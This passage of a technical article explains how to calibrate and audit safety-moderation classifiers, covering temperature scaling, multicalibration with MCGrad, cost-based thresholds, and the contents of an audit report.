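A remapping g that always rises with the score s keeps the items in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.82 in the worked sample. Flagging items with g(s) above g(t) also selects the same items as flagging those with s above t. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses two items, whereas histogram binning can reverse them if a higher bin has a lower observed rate.

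The verdicts change if the team remaps the scores but keeps the old threshold. Temperature scaling leaves decisions unchanged only at a threshold of 0.50, although this limit is often left out. In Hu's tests, the best temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0. After that scaling, a threshold of 0.25 corresponds to an original score of about 0.00005, so an operator who kept 0.25 would flag almost everything. The team therefore has to review its thresholds whenever a recalibrated classifier goes live.

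### Gains measured on moderation models

Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the Safety-Flag items and measured ECE on the other half, averaging over 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
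| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With this many items, chance alone would give an ECE of up to about 0.03, so most of the models have little measurable calibration error left. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of benign items. Temperature scaling can't correct that bias toward flagging, so Platt scaling would be the obvious next step.

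The gains were much smaller when Liu and colleagues tested dedicated guard models. They fitted each temperature on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and used it on all their other datasets. The average ECE on responses fell by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for eight of the nine models and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. On prompts, Llama Guard improved the most, from 28.5% to 26.3%, but most of that drop came from XSTest itself. On the other six prompt datasets, its ECE fell by an average of only 0.7 points.

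The two studies used different models, but the choice of fitting data probably explains much of the difference in their results. Hu fitted and tested on the same mix of benchmarks, which is closer to what an operator with labels from live traffic could do. Gupta and Ramdas point out that recalibration needs fresh, representative data and may have to be repeated when the data change.

Liu and colleagues also tried two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration divides the model's probabilities by those it gives to a blank input, on the theory that a blank shows the model's bias. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for most models, but WildGuard's rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. If the corrected probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, a risk probability of 0.01 becomes 0.67.

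Batch calibration divides each prediction by the model's average over a batch of items, which pulls the verdicts towards an even split between safe and harmful. On HarmBench's prompts, which are all harmful, this raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. Neither method is a safe substitute for labels when the share of harmful items is far from 50%.

### Testing the correction on new labels

A lower ECE is not enough to show that a correction worked. When Chidambaram and Ge gave every prediction of an image classifier the same confidence, ECE fell from 9.4% to 0.2%, but cross-entropy rose from 0.65 to 1.45. Temperature scaling reduced ECE only to 2.6%, but it lowered cross-entropy to 0.57. Isotonic regression and histogram binning had infinite cross-entropy because they gave some correct answers a probability of zero.

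A team should therefore compare the old and new scores on freshly labeled items, using a proper scoring rule as well as ECE. Using the same items for both sets of scores removes much of the noise from the comparison. If the observed rates in the worked sample are the true ones, remapping to them should improve the Brier score by 0.0051. With 1,000 new items, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.0021. A sample of that size is usually enough to show an improvement but not to measure it precisely.

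### Costs and thresholds

The earlier rule flags items whose risk is above F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 3, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. An operator using the raw scores in the worked sample would therefore flag the 100 items scored 0.30. Since 80 of these are harmless, flagging all 100 gives a loss of 80, while leaving them unflagged would give 20 misses and a loss of 60. Over the whole sample, the loss is 242 with the raw scores and 222 with the observed rates.

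The operator could get the same saving by keeping the raw scores and raising the threshold to about 0.37, which corresponds to a true risk of 25% on the fitted Platt line. This is the easiest remedy if the scores are used for only one decision. But the operator would have to convert the threshold again whenever the cost ratio changed, and still couldn't sum the scores to estimate the number of violations.

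The saving is also uncertain. With 20 violations in 100 items, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 13% to 29%, which includes the threshold. About 560 reviews at that score would be needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 25%.

Miscalibration changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the stated risk and the true one. In the worked sample, this happens for thresholds between 0.02 and 0.03, 0.20 and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, or 0.70 and 0.90. An operator who considers a miss 5 to 30 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold between 0.03 and 0.17, and would make the same decisions with the raw scores as with the observed rates. That operator doesn't need to recalibrate, and neither does a team that only sends the highest-scoring 1% of items to reviewers. The miscalibration may still matter if anyone else uses the scores as probabilities.

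### When the classifier has to improve

Even perfect remapping lowers the cost in the example above only to 222. The remaining cost comes from violating and harmless items that share a score. This kind of uncertainty accounts for 94% of the worked sample's Brier score.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a program that decided which inputs a simple, interpretable model could handle in place of a more complex one. Across 35 datasets, recalibrating the program's scores cut the average ECE from 0.215 to 0.066, but the share of inputs it could safely pass to the simple model stayed at 24.3%, because that share was limited by how well the program ranked the inputs.

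Ranking also determines how much human review helps. When people took over the half of Hu's items on which a model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Adjusting the temperature would not change these figures, because it does not change the ranking.

A larger model is not always better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had a worse Brier score than the 9-billion-parameter version (0.166 against 0.119) and worse cross-entropy (0.51 against 0.40). The earlier results from Berta and colleagues suggest that a team should compare candidates only after remapping each one's scores. A new classifier or added context changes the scores, so the old remapping no longer applies.

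### Correcting many groups at once

Using one remapping for all items can leave scores too high in some groups and too low in others. In the earlier example, items scored 0.10 had a violation rate of 2% under a privacy policy and 18% under a harassment policy. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, where groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination. The paper's algorithm searches for a group and score range where the average error is too large, shifts those scores, and repeats until no such cases remain.

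Meta uses a different algorithm, MCGrad, which Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe in *MCGRAD*. Engineers list features, such as age and country, instead of defining groups. MCGrad then trains gradient-boosted decision trees, a model made of many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The trees take the features and the classifier's current score as input, and MCGrad adds their output to the score's log-odds. Including the score lets the trees find errors that occur only in, say, high-scoring items from one country.

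Each correction changes the scores and can create new errors, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new scores as input. It stops when the cross-entropy on held-out data no longer improves. If even the first round makes it worse, MCGrad returns the original scores. To keep the trees from separating very small groups of items, MCGrad also requires the sum of s(1 − s) over each group, where s is an item's score, to be at least 20 by default. At a score of 0.02, that takes about 1,000 items, which is a sensible precaution where violations are rare.

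*Beyond average* (Barlow and Titherington, 2026) reports that MCGrad, which was presented at the data-mining conference KDD 2026, makes more than a million predictions per second. Meta has used it on hundreds of production models. In live tests on 27 of these models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods.

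| Change in cross-entropy | 120 models | 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models that improved | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| 10th percentile | −26.5% | −16.3% |
| Median | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| 90th percentile | +0.02% | +1.75% |

The typical gain was small, but a few models improved greatly. Ordinary recalibration might have produced many of the same gains, since the models on this platform had not been calibrated. Some models got worse, as the last row shows, although Barlow and Titherington say that MCGrad is guaranteed not to harm the original model. Tax and colleagues traced most of the declines they checked to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data, and they warn that MCGrad can also do harm when traffic changes. MCGrad handles only yes-or-no labels, and they have not tested it on text or images.

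A serious objection to these corrections is that a model already trained to a very low loss should have few group errors left, because correcting a group's error lowers the loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested it in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* by running two older multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. On tables of personal and financial data, models that were already calibrated gained little or nothing. The algorithms also needed careful tuning and held-out data, which in one case lowered accuracy by about 2%.

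Multicalibration algorithms helped more on text and images, but ordinary methods sometimes worked as well. The most relevant test for safety used Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, with groups such as comments that mention Muslims. A multicalibration algorithm cut the worst group's smooth ECE from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression, which ignored the groups, cut it to 0.032. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), multicalibration did not improve an image classifier that had an ECE of 1.0%. Temperature and Platt scaling raised its ECE to about 1.5%, though that difference was within the variation between runs.

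Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues. On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. But the original model was a logistic regression, and MCGrad added up to 35 rounds of boosted trees trained on features from the same data. Much of the improvement could have come from replacing a weak model with a stronger one. This explanation fits the 27 live tests less well, because the original models in those tests were already boosted trees.

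More theory is unlikely to settle the matter. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that methods like MCGrad can achieve multicalibration if their trees are expressive enough, but more expressive trees need more data.

The objection is weaker when the guard model's input omits the group, such as the account type, because training can't remove errors that depend on information the model never receives. A sensible plan is to fit one correction for all items, check the groups on fresh labels, and add a separate intercept only where a convincing gap remains. In the policy example, adding 0.68 to the log-odds for harassment and subtracting 1.69 for privacy changes a probability of 0.10 to 0.18 for harassment and 0.02 for privacy. Unlike a single remapping, separate intercepts change the ranking of items, so they can also reduce the remaining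 uncertainty.

### What an audit report must state

Other teams can use an audit only if they know what it measured and how. Given the earlier assumptions about reviewers, the report on the worked sample would contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Chance that a randomly chosen reviewer flags the item; results for reference labels given separately |
| Sampling | 1,000 items drawn at random, with the traffic they came from and any exclusions |
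| Weights | Equal; otherwise, each item's selection probability |
| Reviewer error rates | False positives 2% (plausible range 1–3%), detection 85% (75–95%), and how they were estimated |
| Brier score | 0.0979 − 0.0236 + 0.0051 = 0.0793 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.3465 − 0.0858 + 0.0149 = 0.2756, with no clipping |
| Averages under perfect calibration | ECE 0.014 (observed 0.036); Brier miscalibration 0.00065; cross-entropy miscalibration 0.0025 |
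| Intervals | One for each score, such as 53–83% for the violation rate at 0.90 |
| Groups | Items, expected violations and violations found for each policy, language and user type |
| Date | When the items were drawn and when reviewers labelled them |
| Version | Classifier, exact prompt, policy text and any remapping already applied |

The report breaks each of the two scores into base-rate uncertainty, minus resolution, plus miscalibration. If the auditor grouped scores into bins, they should explain how, and whether the bins and the main test were chosen before anyone saw the labels. They should also list the changes that would require a new audit, such as a new classifier version or a revised policy.
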